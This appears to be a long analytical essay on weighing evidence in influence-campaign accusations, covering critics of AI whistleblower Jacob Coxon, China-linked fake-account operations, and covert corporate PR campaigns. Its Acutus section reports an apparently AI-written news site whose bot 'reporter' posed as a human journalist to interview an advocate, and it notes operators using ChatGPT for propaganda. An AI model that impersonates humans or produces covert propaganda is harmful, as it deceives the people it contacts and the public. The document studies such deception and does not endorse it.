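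If all of this is correct, Coxon was worried about AI before he worked on it. *Who is Jacob Coxon* traces the worry to his schooldays, when he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A fear that he held for ten years, mostly without an audience, is probably genuine, and Goertzel himself says it "seems heartfelt". But its early origin also makes Coxon less valuable as an insider, because he can't have acquired the fear from what he saw at OpenAI or Anthropic, although what he saw may have strengthened it. Goertzel is right that readers needed to know this.

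The scholarship adds little to the accusation against Coxon. A foundation that offers money to people concerned about the long-term future will attract applicants who already fear AI, so he probably held that belief before he received the money. A $20,159 scholarship in 2022 is also a poor explanation for his resignation in 2026, which cost him his first Anthropic shares.

Critics of AI regulation were making arguments about funding well before Coxon resigned. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the investor David Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on "propaganda money", much of which he said came from effective altruists. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Differences between the two countries' governments, newspapers and job markets could explain that gap without any propaganda.

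Capital Research Center (2024) had used the argument against another whistleblower, Frances Haugen, calling her "phony" and pointing to support from the billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Haugen had copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents, whose contents did not depend on Omidyar's money.

The centre's record is disputed. In a Politico newsletter, Wendler and Barnes (2026) quote Michael Clauw of the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, who said that the centre's reasons for going after particular groups often do not stand up to scrutiny. The centre has profiled his group, so he is not a neutral judge. Scott Walter, the centre's president, answered that his rule for staff is "if you can't document it, don't say it in public". Under that rule, Thayer could publish a list of who shared Coxon's post and who pays them, but he would need more evidence before calling it a "VERY sophisticated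 and well-funded PR operation".

Some critics extend the suspicion to the press. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes the Tarbell Center, which uses donors' money to place journalists in newsrooms and grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The Examiner acknowledges that the host outlets check the fellows' stories like any others. Donors may get more coverage of AI this way, which could help explain why a story spreads widely, but that doesn't affect whether Coxon was right.

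Elon Musk called the affair a "psy op", but his remark identified no organiser and no act that anyone could check, so it adds only a competitor's opinion.

### The PR firm

The most specific evidence came from Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics. On 24 September it reported that DEY., a PR firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. He had earlier told Fox News that no third parties were involved. SmokingJoe (2026) copied Pirate Wires' summary to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The summary makes several claims, some better supported than others.

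| Claim | Support given in the summary | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews | "Familiar sources", so more than one person | Emails between DEY. and the journalists |
| Coxon had denied working with outside organisations | His own public statement | The recording |
| DEY. booked Nate Soares, another AI safety advocate, ahead of time for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement | One source with direct knowledge | Dated bookings, and the subject DEY. proposed |
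| Somebody is "behind" the public alarm | Only the claims above | Contracts, invoices, early drafts of the posts |

The first claim is easy to believe. Dozens of reporters and producers must know who answered when they asked for Coxon, so someone would soon have contradicted a false report. An email in which DEY. arranged an interview would prove that the firm was helping Coxon on the day it was sent, but it would not show when he first spoke to the firm, who was paying, or who wrote his posts.

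The help Coxon received after 8 September does not prove that there was planning before that date. Axios reported more than 115 million views by the following day. A researcher with no public profile suddenly had to deal with much of the world's press. A firm that already represented people in his field was an obvious one to call, or it might have called him. A sincere whistleblower would need such help at least as much as a hired one, since whoever hired the latter would presumably have prepared him for interviews.

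Only the claim about Soares concerns events before the posts. If DEY. was offering him to producers in early September to discuss a resignation that had not yet happened, somebody at the firm knew it was coming. But this comes from one unnamed person, and "preemptively", the word Pirate Wires uses, may be that person's guess at the firm's reasons. A firm with such clients probably arranges interviews for Soares often, so the timing could be a coincidence. DEY. could also have heard the news from a journalist, because reporters with an exclusive commonly ask experts for comment before they publish.

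Coxon could have been sincere even if DEY. had planned the entire launch, since an accuser gets one chance to explain himself and the company has a department for replying. To show that he was a front, Pirate Wires would need evidence that somebody else chose the message or that he didn't believe it. Drafts of his posts that another person wrote before he had decided to resign would be good initial evidence.

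Who paid the firm matters more. If Coxon paid it himself, he bought a service. If an organisation that lobbies for AI regulation paid, the public should have been told, for the same reason that doctors want to know who sponsored a drug trial. The Pirate Wires summary doesn't name a payer or include a reply from Coxon or DEY.

Other outlets made the report sound firmer than that. Smith (2026) covered it for RedState the next day under the headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*. The Pirate Wires post, the Free Republic copy and the RedState article should count as one report. Readers should treat its unnamed sources like those who told Reuters that OpenAI's legal advisers had resisted a wider investigation. The report's sources give journalists good reason to question Coxon and DEY, but they don't establish that he lied.

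### What a false denial would cost him

Whether Coxon lied depends on when DEY. began work and how he understood the question. If DEY. began after the Fox interview, his answer was true when he gave it. If he thought the question was about his decision to resign, he may not have regarded a booking agent as involved. He would have no such excuse if DEY. had arranged the interview itself, and Fox's producers would know whether it had.

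A knowing lie would be serious, because the question was meant to help viewers decide whether to trust him. By lying, he would have hidden who was behind the publicity, which would bring it closer to a coordinated reputational attack than hiring DEY. could. But people with true stories also have a motive to deny having a publicist, because they know their opponents will use it against them. Such a lie should therefore reduce confidence in Coxon's other statements less than a lie about events inside Anthropic would. The public doesn't have to rely on his word for several of those statements.

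| Coxon's claim | How far it depends on his word |
|---|---|
| Executives express fear in private | Entirely, until he names them or they confirm it |
| He left two months before his equity vested | Largely, though Anthropic's records could confirm it |
| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety | Largely, but he had little reason to invent something that weakens his case |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Not for Hubinger, who said so himself, or for the executives who signed the 2023 statement |
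| The companies are racing towards self-improving AI | Little, since Anthropic has itself said that self-improvement is happening faster than it expected |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Not at all, since others can examine the arguments |

Most of the claims a legislator might act on are in the lower half of the table, and they depend very little on whether anyone lied about DEY. A senator who wants to know whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence can ask Hubinger and Amodei, under oath if necessary, without calling Coxon.

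## Fake accounts against OpenAI and rare-earth companies, 2022 to 2026

Coxon's critics produced no evidence that fake accounts had spread his posts. Investigators did find fake accounts in two other cases, one targeting rare-earth companies and the other OpenAI. They had strong evidence that the accounts were fake and reasonable evidence of a link to China, but they could not name the people in charge.

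An *inauthentic account*, or fake account, is a social media account that misrepresents who runs it. An *influence operation* is an effort by a state or a paid contractor to shift opinion through disguised sources. *Attribution* is a finding about who is behind such an operation, given with a stated degree of confidence.

### The campaign against Lynas

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that manufacturers need for phones, electric vehicles and radar. China produced about 60% of the world's supply in 2021, and the Australian company Lynas was the only significant producer outside China. In June 2022 Lynas announced a US$120 million contract with the Pentagon to support a processing plant in Texas.

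By then, fake accounts had been attacking Lynas for months. *The CCP's information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas* (Zhang, 2022) describes a network that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, had tracked since March on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. Its accounts, most of them posing as Western women, claimed that Lynas's refinery in Malaysia was polluting the environment. They told investors not to buy the shares and called for a boycott. After the Pentagon announcement, they posted more often, and some posed as worried Americans.

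The cybersecurity firm Mandiant had followed the network since 2019 under the name DRAGONBRIDGE. Google's Threat Analysis Group also calls it Spamouflage Dragon, according to Butler's *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*. In June 2022 the network targeted two more companies with production plans, Canada's Appia Rare Earths & Uranium and the American company USA Rare Earth, according to the opening of Mandiant's report, which HSToday reprinted.

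Some of the posts were plainly false. One account combined a photograph of a real protest against Lynas with pictures of sick people, including one of a child near an unrelated mine in Guatemala. Another invited people to a protest planned for three years earlier. The operators replied to tweets that mentioned Lynas, and sometimes mistakenly replied to ones that tagged Mark Lynas, an environmental writer with no connection to the company.

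But Malaysian residents had raised genuine concerns about the refinery in 2019. According to Zhang, several reviews since then, including one by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that Lynas complied with the rules. Malaysia extended Lynas's licence in 2020 after the company agreed not to import material carrying low-level radioactive waste. The fake accounts copied the residents' complaints. SecurityWeek reports that the accounts posted in a public Facebook group of Lynas's opponents, but their presence there doesn't affect whether the complaints were valid.

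### From a fake account to China

To attribute a campaign, an investigator must show that the accounts are fake and that one operation runs them, then identify who is behind it. Mandiant began with the profiles. ThePrint's *Pro-China group running online campaign against US rare-earths industry, says cybersecurity firm* quotes the firm's observations that the accounts used stock photographs and usernames made of an English name and a string of digits. CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining* adds that many accounts were created around the same time.

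Each of these signs is weak evidence on its own. Many real people hide their faces, and Twitter suggested names ending in digits to new users. Matching posts on unrelated subjects are better evidence. Mandiant found accounts that published the same inspirational quotes, travel items and sports content as well as the same attacks on Lynas. Unconnected people may criticize the same mining company, but they are unlikely to publish the same unrelated posts as well.

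ASPI found that the accounts had spread attacks on the Chinese virologist Yan Limeng before they mentioned rare earths, and that some reused profile pictures from suspended accounts. Zhang concluded that they "likely" belonged to a network that had targeted Japanese defence policy earlier that year. These other targets are better evidence of who ran the accounts than China's commercial motive is, because a rival mining company or a local environmental group might attack Lynas but would have no reason to smear a virologist.

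The evidence about who ran the network was weaker. Zhang's title attributes the campaign to the Chinese Communist Party, but he supports the description "CCP-backed" with a link to Twitter's 2019 disclosure about operations directed at Hong Kong. Mandiant described the network as promoting China's political interests. According to Mining Weekly's *Pro-China agents posed as activists to protest US, Canada mines*, the firm said it was unclear who was behind the campaign. *Pro-China digital campaign targets mining firms* reports that China's embassy in Washington did not respond to a request for comment.

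Mandiant and ASPI investigated separately and reached their results at the same time, which is good evidence that the accounts were fake and connected. Their conclusions about who ran the accounts were less independent, because both attributed them to a network that Twitter had exposed three years earlier. If the original attribution was wrong, both would have repeated the mistake.

### The claim that ChatGPT data had been stolen

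From late 2025, accounts on X claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) calls the claims "entirely false" and links the accounts to a campaign it named "Tech and Tariffs". The campaign's operators had used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons criticizing American trade and technology policy.

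OpenAI could read what those users typed. They wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Using the vocabulary of China's public security system, they asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and police incidents. They also asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts he ran a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. These users had no reason to think that anyone would read their prompts, so the prompts are harder to dismiss as a disguise than a public username, although anyone can write Chinese to mislead an investigator.

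However, none of the accounts that complained of stolen data appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore had no prompts for the accusation against it, and had to link those accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" through their behaviour on X.

| Evidence | What OpenAI found | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reposts | Stolen-data accounts reposted a "Tech and Tariffs" post about American spies hacking phone networks; accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours | One operation probably ran both groups |
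| Creation dates and followers | The accounts that quoted the stranger's post all dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers and few posts | They were probably fake |
| Suspension | X appeared to have suspended all of those accounts without OpenAI's involvement | They probably broke X's rules |
| Prompts and language | "Tech and Tariffs" users wrote Chinese, used police terms and asked for content that would benefit China | The users probably worked from China, in its interests |
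| Earlier networks | A "Tech and Tariffs" account posted images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had also shared | A possible link, which OpenAI called insufficient to establish a connection |

The follower counts add little to the evidence from the creation dates, because most new accounts have hardly any followers, whoever owns them. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that 90% of fake accounts and 5% of genuine ones are new, which gives a likelihood ratio of 18, and that 95% of fake accounts and 20% of genuine ones have hardly any followers, which gives 4.75. Multiplying these ratios gives about 86, which is too high. If 95% of new fake accounts and 80% of new genuine ones have hardly any followers, the follower count contributes a ratio of only 1.2, and the correct total is about 21.

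Only the shared reposts connect the stolen-data claims to China. OpenAI checked that every account quoting the stranger's post looked inauthentic, so the post probably wasn't just popular that day. But some contractors rent out fake accounts to public relations firms, and a contractor like that could use the same accounts for several customers. One customer might have paid for the cartoons and another for the attack on OpenAI.

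OpenAI's wording allows for this. It judged that the ChatGPT users "likely" originated in China and that the stolen-data accounts were "likely" part of the same X network, but gave no percentages. It could not establish which institution the operators belonged to. OpenAI also noted that the posts came during a tariff dispute and after a Communist Party meeting that made AI an industrial priority. Coxon's critics made the same argument from timing, and it is no stronger here, because the two countries would have been in some dispute on almost any date.

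### How far the posts travelled

Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale, which Brookings published in 2020, to compare the reach of influence operations. He was then at the research company Graphika and now leads threat investigations at OpenAI. The scale puts each campaign in one of six categories, depending on how many platforms and communities it reaches. According to Brookings, this lets analysts estimate impact without measuring whether anybody's behaviour changed.

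*The Breakout Scale* puts an operation in Category One if it spreads within one community on one platform. Category Two covers operations that spread in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform. Higher categories cover operations that spread more widely or enter the mainstream media, and the highest category covers those that bring about a policy response or a call to violence.

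OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One. The posts stayed on X, and most got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI found no popular, authentic account that repeated the stolen-data claims. The rare-earth campaign did only slightly better. One Facebook post got 126 likes, though Zhang could not tell whether they came from real people, and an investment account said it was shocked by the allegations against Lynas. Lynas first heard of the campaign from Mandiant. Lynas's chief executive later complained of daily attacks, according to Mining Weekly's *China-linked bots attacking rare earths producer ‘every day’*.

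A low rating is reassuring only for campaigns that need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works less well for operations that don't need wide exposure. A forged document that deceives one regulator would be rated Category One until the regulator acted on it.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI itself investigated the stolen-data claims against it, whereas Lynas had left the investigation to others. Only OpenAI could see the prompts. Outsiders could look at the screenshots it published, but its report did not include the number of accounts it had found.

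Some support came from X, which had suspended the accounts on its own. X belongs to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, so it had little reason to protect OpenAI's reputation. But platforms suspend accounts for many kinds of spam, often automatically, and a suspension doesn't show who ran an account.

Outsiders learned more about the other campaign OpenAI reported, "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips about data centres driving up household electricity bills. OpenAI judged that the operators were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had uploaded a work report on building accounts that would evade detection. They also asked for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, an unlikely request from an American worried about electricity bills.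 OpenAI did not name the company.

In August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. The announcement had 3.2 million views but did not name the accounts. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so X and OpenAI had probably found the same operation. Linvill's search confirms that the posts existed and that hardly anyone read them, but not that a Chinese contractor wrote them.

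OpenAI and X both have a commercial interest in discrediting opposition to data centres. Novaknown's *China-Linked Bots Didn’t Create America’s Data-Center Revolt* (2026) points out that OpenAI had leased a 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas. But OpenAI reported that the campaign had no meaningful reach, and Nimmo told reporters that "the debate existed already". Both statements go against OpenAI's commercial interest, so they deserve more trust than its description of the operators.

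Outside researchers used to get more data. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls that in October 2022 Twitter gave her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks. About 84% of their 705,864 tweets had no likes. She explains that a platform's private data, such as login patterns and device details, may show where a network operates without establishing who directs it. OpenAI could let researchers examine the prompts and account lists in confidence, as Twitter did with its data, and say whether they agree with the attribution.

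### When a fake account is right

The accounts that complained of stolen ChatGPT data offered only their own experience as evidence. Exposing the accounts as fake showed that this experience was invented, which left the accusation without support, though outsiders still could not rule out a theft.

Exposing the electricity accounts had no such effect, because they had linked to genuine news stories. Many of these were about capacity auctions, through which PJM, an American grid operator, pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Novaknown cites PJM's independent market monitor, who concluded that existing and forecast data centres were a main cause of higher prices in the auction for 2025/26. But the monitor also blamed flaws in the auction's design, one of which added $7 billion to the payments. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) cites a Bloomberg analysis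 that found price rises of up to 267% in areas near data centres, though these rises may have other causes as well.

Part of the claim is therefore well supported, but people can reasonably dispute how much of a household's bill it explains. If a propagandist would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, the repetition has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change a reader's belief. Thinking the claim is false because Chinese accounts repeated it assumes that propagandists avoid the truth.

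The campaign also cannot explain public opposition to data centres. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from the spring. The 90 posts, which almost nobody saw in January, did not persuade the roughly 30 million people that this increase represents.

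Some investors went further and accused named people. Kevin O'Leary, who was developing a huge data centre in Utah, said on Fox News that he had found two Chinese "cells" there, a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah and a political consultancy. Both denied it. The nonprofit's communications director said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Posts about electricity by Chinese bots on X are not evidence against a nonprofit in Utah.

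A fake local page run from abroad may have no government backing. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes "Indiana Life", a Facebook account based in Bangladesh with 44,000 followers, which repeatedly warned that data centres would harm the state. It had a far larger audience than the accounts Linvill found. But WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, which had tracked the debate for a year, said pages of this type may exist only to make money. Anger about data centres attracts readers, so a page owner can earn advertising income without caring who wins the argument.

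### Real and invented insiders

OpenAI's report describes no operation that used a former employee of an AI company, real or invented, and Zhang describes no fake employee of Lynas. This is limited evidence about how often anyone tries this tactic, because OpenAI mainly sees operators who use ChatGPT. It had reported in February that China's covert operations emphasise Chinese models run on the operators' own computers.

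Inventing an insider would be risky because a reporter can ask the company or former colleagues whether the person worked there, so an operator would do better to encourage a real one. The "Data Center Bandwagon" team tried something close to this with a former Chinese police officer living in the United States. Posing as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers, they wanted him to expose America's "dark side", and they asked ChatGPT for messages to a YouTuber urging that he speak about the failures of American policy.

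If the same team had written to a former AI researcher, he might have taken the messages for ordinary public support and never learned who sent them. He would still be sincere, and his documents would be as genuine as before. A reporter who found out about the messages should check whether the researcher's story changed after they arrived, and give more weight to what he had said or written earlier.

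## Covert campaigns paid for by companies and industry groups, 2011 to 2026

Private companies run covert campaigns too. Between 2011 and 2022, Facebook used three American firms to push damaging stories about its competitors and critics, and each time reporters identified it as the client. In 2026, researchers uncovered similar work on behalf of the AI industry, much of it aimed at people who wanted AI regulated. They had good evidence of how the campaigns worked but weaker evidence of who paid for them.

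### Google, 2011

In May 2011 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller asked Christopher Soghoian, a graduate student well known for his work on online privacy, to write an opinion piece attacking Google. Heussner (2011), in *Facebook Denies 'Smear' Campaign Against Google*, quotes the firm's offer to "assist in the drafting" and to place the piece somewhere like *The Washington Post* or Politico. Soghoian asked who the client was, and when the firm wouldn't tell him, he published the emails.

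Burson wanted Soghoian to write about Social Circle, which showed Gmail users information about their friends and their friends' friends. According to The Week's *Facebook's 'scummy' scheme to hurt Google*, Burson told reporters that Google had designed it to "scrape private data and build deeply personal dossiers on millions of users". Heussner writes that the information was already public on the web, so "private data" was wrong. People may still reasonably object when a company gathers scattered facts about them in one place, and Facebook later said that this was its concern. Soghoian thought Burson was exaggerating. Ortutay (2011), in *Facebook-Google rivalry intensifies with PR fiasco*, reports that Marc Rotenberg, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center, saw far more pressing problems, including Google's street-level photography.

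Dan Lyons of the Daily Beast identified Facebook as the client. He wouldn't disclose how he had found out, but Facebook and Burson both confirmed it. Facebook denied that it had authorised a smear and said it had wanted "third parties to verify" that people disapproved of what Google was doing. An article that the accuser's agency helps to write provides little independent verification. Burson said that Facebook had asked it to keep the client's name secret, and that the agency should have refused the job on those terms.

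### George Soros and TikTok, 2018 and 2022

In November 2018 *The New York Times* reported that Facebook had been using Definers Public Affairs, an opposition research firm founded by veterans of Republican campaigns. That summer Definers had sent reporters a document portraying the financier George Soros as the hidden force behind Freedom from Facebook, a coalition that wanted regulators to break up the company.

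The document was right that Soros's Open Society Foundations had given money to groups in the coalition. But the foundation said it had given nothing to the coalition itself or to any campaign against Facebook, and the coalition's main early funder was David Magerman, a former hedge fund executive. Definers had presented grants to member groups as evidence of control over the campaign. Some of Jacob Coxon's critics made a similar unsupported inference when they linked his old scholarship to his resignation.

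Definers also had a close affiliate called NTK Network, a website that looked like a news outlet and attacked Google and Apple. It had few readers, but larger conservative outlets often picked up its stories.

Facebook dropped Definers within a day. It denied having asked the firm to write articles or spread misinformation, and said reporters had long known that Definers worked for it, though readers had not. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, said at first that she hadn't known Facebook had hired the firm. A week later the outgoing head of communications, Elliot Schrage, admitted that his team had asked for research on Soros, and Sandberg acknowledged that some of the firm's work had been in material she received. An executive may not know what a contractor is doing, so even an honest first denial is weak evidence until someone has searched the company's emails.

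Leaked emails exposed the third campaign. In March 2022 Taylor Lorenz and Drew Harwell reported in *The Washington Post* that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was paying the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory to turn people against TikTok. The firm placed opinion pieces and letters in regional newspapers without disclosing Meta's role. It also encouraged local coverage of dangerous "challenges" that teenagers were supposedly spreading on TikTok. One of these, a dare to slap a teacher, had never existed on TikTok, and the rumour about it had started on Facebook.

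Other material was merely selective. Many people with no link to Meta worried about a Chinese-owned app that collected data on children, and someone who signed a letter about it may have been sincere. Meta replied that all platforms should face scrutiny that matches their growing success. Zac Moffatt, Targeted Victory's chief executive, said that its work for Meta was public knowledge and that the firm was proud of it.

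### A reporter called Michael Chen

Moffatt later co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. Its $125 million came mainly from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors.

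In April 2026 a reporter called Michael Chen, from a news site called The Wire by Acutus, emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen gave the full title of an article he had supposedly not yet written, asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent the email to Tyler Johnston of the watchdog The Midas Project.

Johnston (2026), in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, could not trace the supposed reporter. A program that detects AI writing flagged the email, and classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-written and another 28% as partly so. Detectors make mistakes, so the site's own code was better evidence. It included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. A public database recorded how each article was made. The typical editorial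 review took 44 seconds, and the site published 42 articles that its own automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

The code shows that Acutus had software for interviewing people. Together with the detector's result and the missing reporter, this makes it very likely, though not certain, that the software wrote to Calvin. Some of the people Acutus quoted were real, including Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor. Fuller wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists. He had apparently been helping someone's publicity campaign without knowing it.

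Hardly anyone read the site, but it could still do harm. John Sherman, an AI safety advocate, said on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus then asked the clients of his video business whether they would go on working with him, which could lose him customers even if nobody read the article.

### From the website to the super PAC

To find out who ran Acutus, Johnston started with the people who had shared its articles. Only four posts on X had linked to it, and Patrick Hynes, president of the PR firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Hynes lives in New Hampshire, which Acutus covered in surprising detail. Acutus also quoted him as an expert and published articles that suited several of his clients. Any one of these facts might be a coincidence, but few other people would have wanted that mix of subjects.

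Novus listed Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive had co-founded Leading the Future. This part of the evidence was weaker, because Targeted Victory has many customers and could have hired Novus for any of them, or for something other than Acutus. Suppose, using invented figures, that there was a 90% chance that Novus ran the site, a 60% chance that, if so, Targeted Victory paid for the AI articles, and a 70% chance that, if it did, it paid on behalf of Leading the Future. The probability that all three are true would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%. Johnston was therefore right to write that the super PAC "appears to be" funding the site.

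Leading the Future then provided better evidence in a statement reproduced by Obsolete, a newsletter sharply critical of OpenAI. The group said that a vendor had apparently used Acutus "without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's contract. Because this admission is so damaging, it is very likely that one of the group's contractors had used Acutus, but it doesn't show that Leading the Future ordered the articles.

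The statement did not name the vendor. If it was Targeted Victory, a founder of the super PAC ran the firm responsible, and the claim of ignorance would be hard to believe. The claim would be easier to believe if the vendor was a small subcontractor. Super PACs have to report their payments to vendors, but those reports usually don't show whom the vendors paid, so investigators would need the contract and invoices.

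Linking the campaign to OpenAI requires a further inference. In June, OpenAI stated that Brockman had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that the company neither directed the group nor could see into its operations. Obsolete cites several facts that cast doubt on this. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had helped set up the super PAC, though he said he was no longer involved. Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, had referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter. He should know who funds his group, so the message is evidence against OpenAI's denial. But many people in Washington think Leading the Future speaks for OpenAI, and he may have written "OpenAI" when he meant Brockman.

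Later accounts skipped some of these steps. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm*, published in August, calls Acutus a site "backed by massive companies, Super PACs and PR firms", although it accepts that the denials may be true. It reports that Acutus had published nothing new since Johnston's article.

### Paid influencers and a false critic

A marketing agency called SM4 offered Taylor Lorenz money to spread a message about the dangers of Chinese AI on behalf of Build American AI. Lorenz, who had helped expose the TikTok campaign, wrote about the offer for WIRED in May 2026. She reported that agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a single TikTok video. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the agencies suggested talking about jobs, data privacy and national security. Many officials and independent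 researchers share those worries about China, so the payments don't show that the message was false. But videos paid for by the same campaign can't be counted as independent opinions.

Build American AI also advertised for supporters. It boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates, and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on the advertisements, or roughly a dollar per advocate. Those people presumably did agree to sign, but signing after seeing an advertisement shows mild agreement and is little evidence of how many people would have organised by themselves.

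Accounts that impersonate critics are more deceptive. By June, Lorenz and Johnston had connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who feared AI, and "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property, John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC later blamed such language for the attack. If people working for the super PAC ran the account, they had fabricated evidence for their own side's accusation.

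Some of the posts read like parody. In one, John Doomer boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage the ventilation of their data centres. The operator may have been amusing himself rather than carrying out an approved plan. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states in its title that the super PAC was paying for the posts, but its text claims only that the accounts were tied to people connected with the super PAC. It also reports that the posts were spread almost entirely by affiliates of the super PAC, plus OpenAI's Jason Kwon, who had accused Elon Musk in April of directing a press campaign against Altman. Kwon may have shared a post without knowing who was behind it.

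AI developers were also targets. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to share articles about AI over more than a year. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" and insufficiently loyal to the Trump administration, and others defended selling Nvidia's chips to China. Only three articles took a cautious view of AI. Most of the posts gave no sign that they were paid for.

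The links in the posts exposed the campaigns. They sent readers to the articles through an intermediate address that recorded which influencer had referred them. Many of the final addresses included the label "urban_legend", and Urban Legend is a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks. This is strong evidence of who organised the posts, but much weaker evidence of who commissioned them. One influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks, which suggests but does not prove who the client was. The evidence for Nvidia's involvement was mostly that it stood to benefit, but so did its shareholders and anyone else who wanted to sell chips to China.

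Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* links an Israeli influence operation to a network that promoted Nvidia. Someone may have paid the operation to help Nvidia, but that customer was not necessarily Nvidia itself.

### How investigators find a hidden sponsor

| Evidence | Campaign | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails published by the person the firm approached | Burson-Marsteller | A client was hiding its name | Which client |
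| Internal emails | Targeted Victory | The client, the methods and the aim | What each letter writer knew |
| Website code and database | Acutus | Software produced the articles | Who paid for them |
| Published client list | Acutus | Novus had worked for Targeted Victory | On whose behalf |
| A recruit who talked | Build American AI | The agency, the message and the price | Who gave the nonprofit its money |
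| Tracking links | Urban Legend | One company organised the posts | Who hired it, in most cases |

Advertising archives help when a sponsor buys advertisements openly. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns in the midterm elections. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A voter could not have learned from any single advertisement that AI money was involved, but anyone who compared them could see that the sponsors' views on MAGA were not the reason for the spending.

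A campaign that needs many recruits is hard to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency approaches twenty people and each has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. People who allege a large paid campaign should therefore be able to explain why no participant has come forward. But influencers who earn money from each click have good reason to keep quiet. If 80 of them each have only a 1% chance of talking, the chance that all stay silent is still 45%.

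All the campaigns in the table were exposed, so they are a poor guide to how often such campaigns happen. Soghoian refused to write the article and Calvin was suspicious of his interviewer, but nobody has a record of the writers who agreed or the experts who answered the questions without suspicion.

### Investigators with a stake

Most of the people who exposed the 2026 campaigns opposed the groups they were investigating. OpenAI had subpoenaed Johnston's organisation and Calvin's in 2025, and Johnston wrote that the same political operation had used an anonymous account to attack him personally. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns for regulation. Lorenz worked with Johnston on the report about the X accounts, so that report and Johnston's article on Acutus are not independent. A commenter on the article suggested that Johnston say where his own funding came from, which was a fair request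 because he investigates hidden money.

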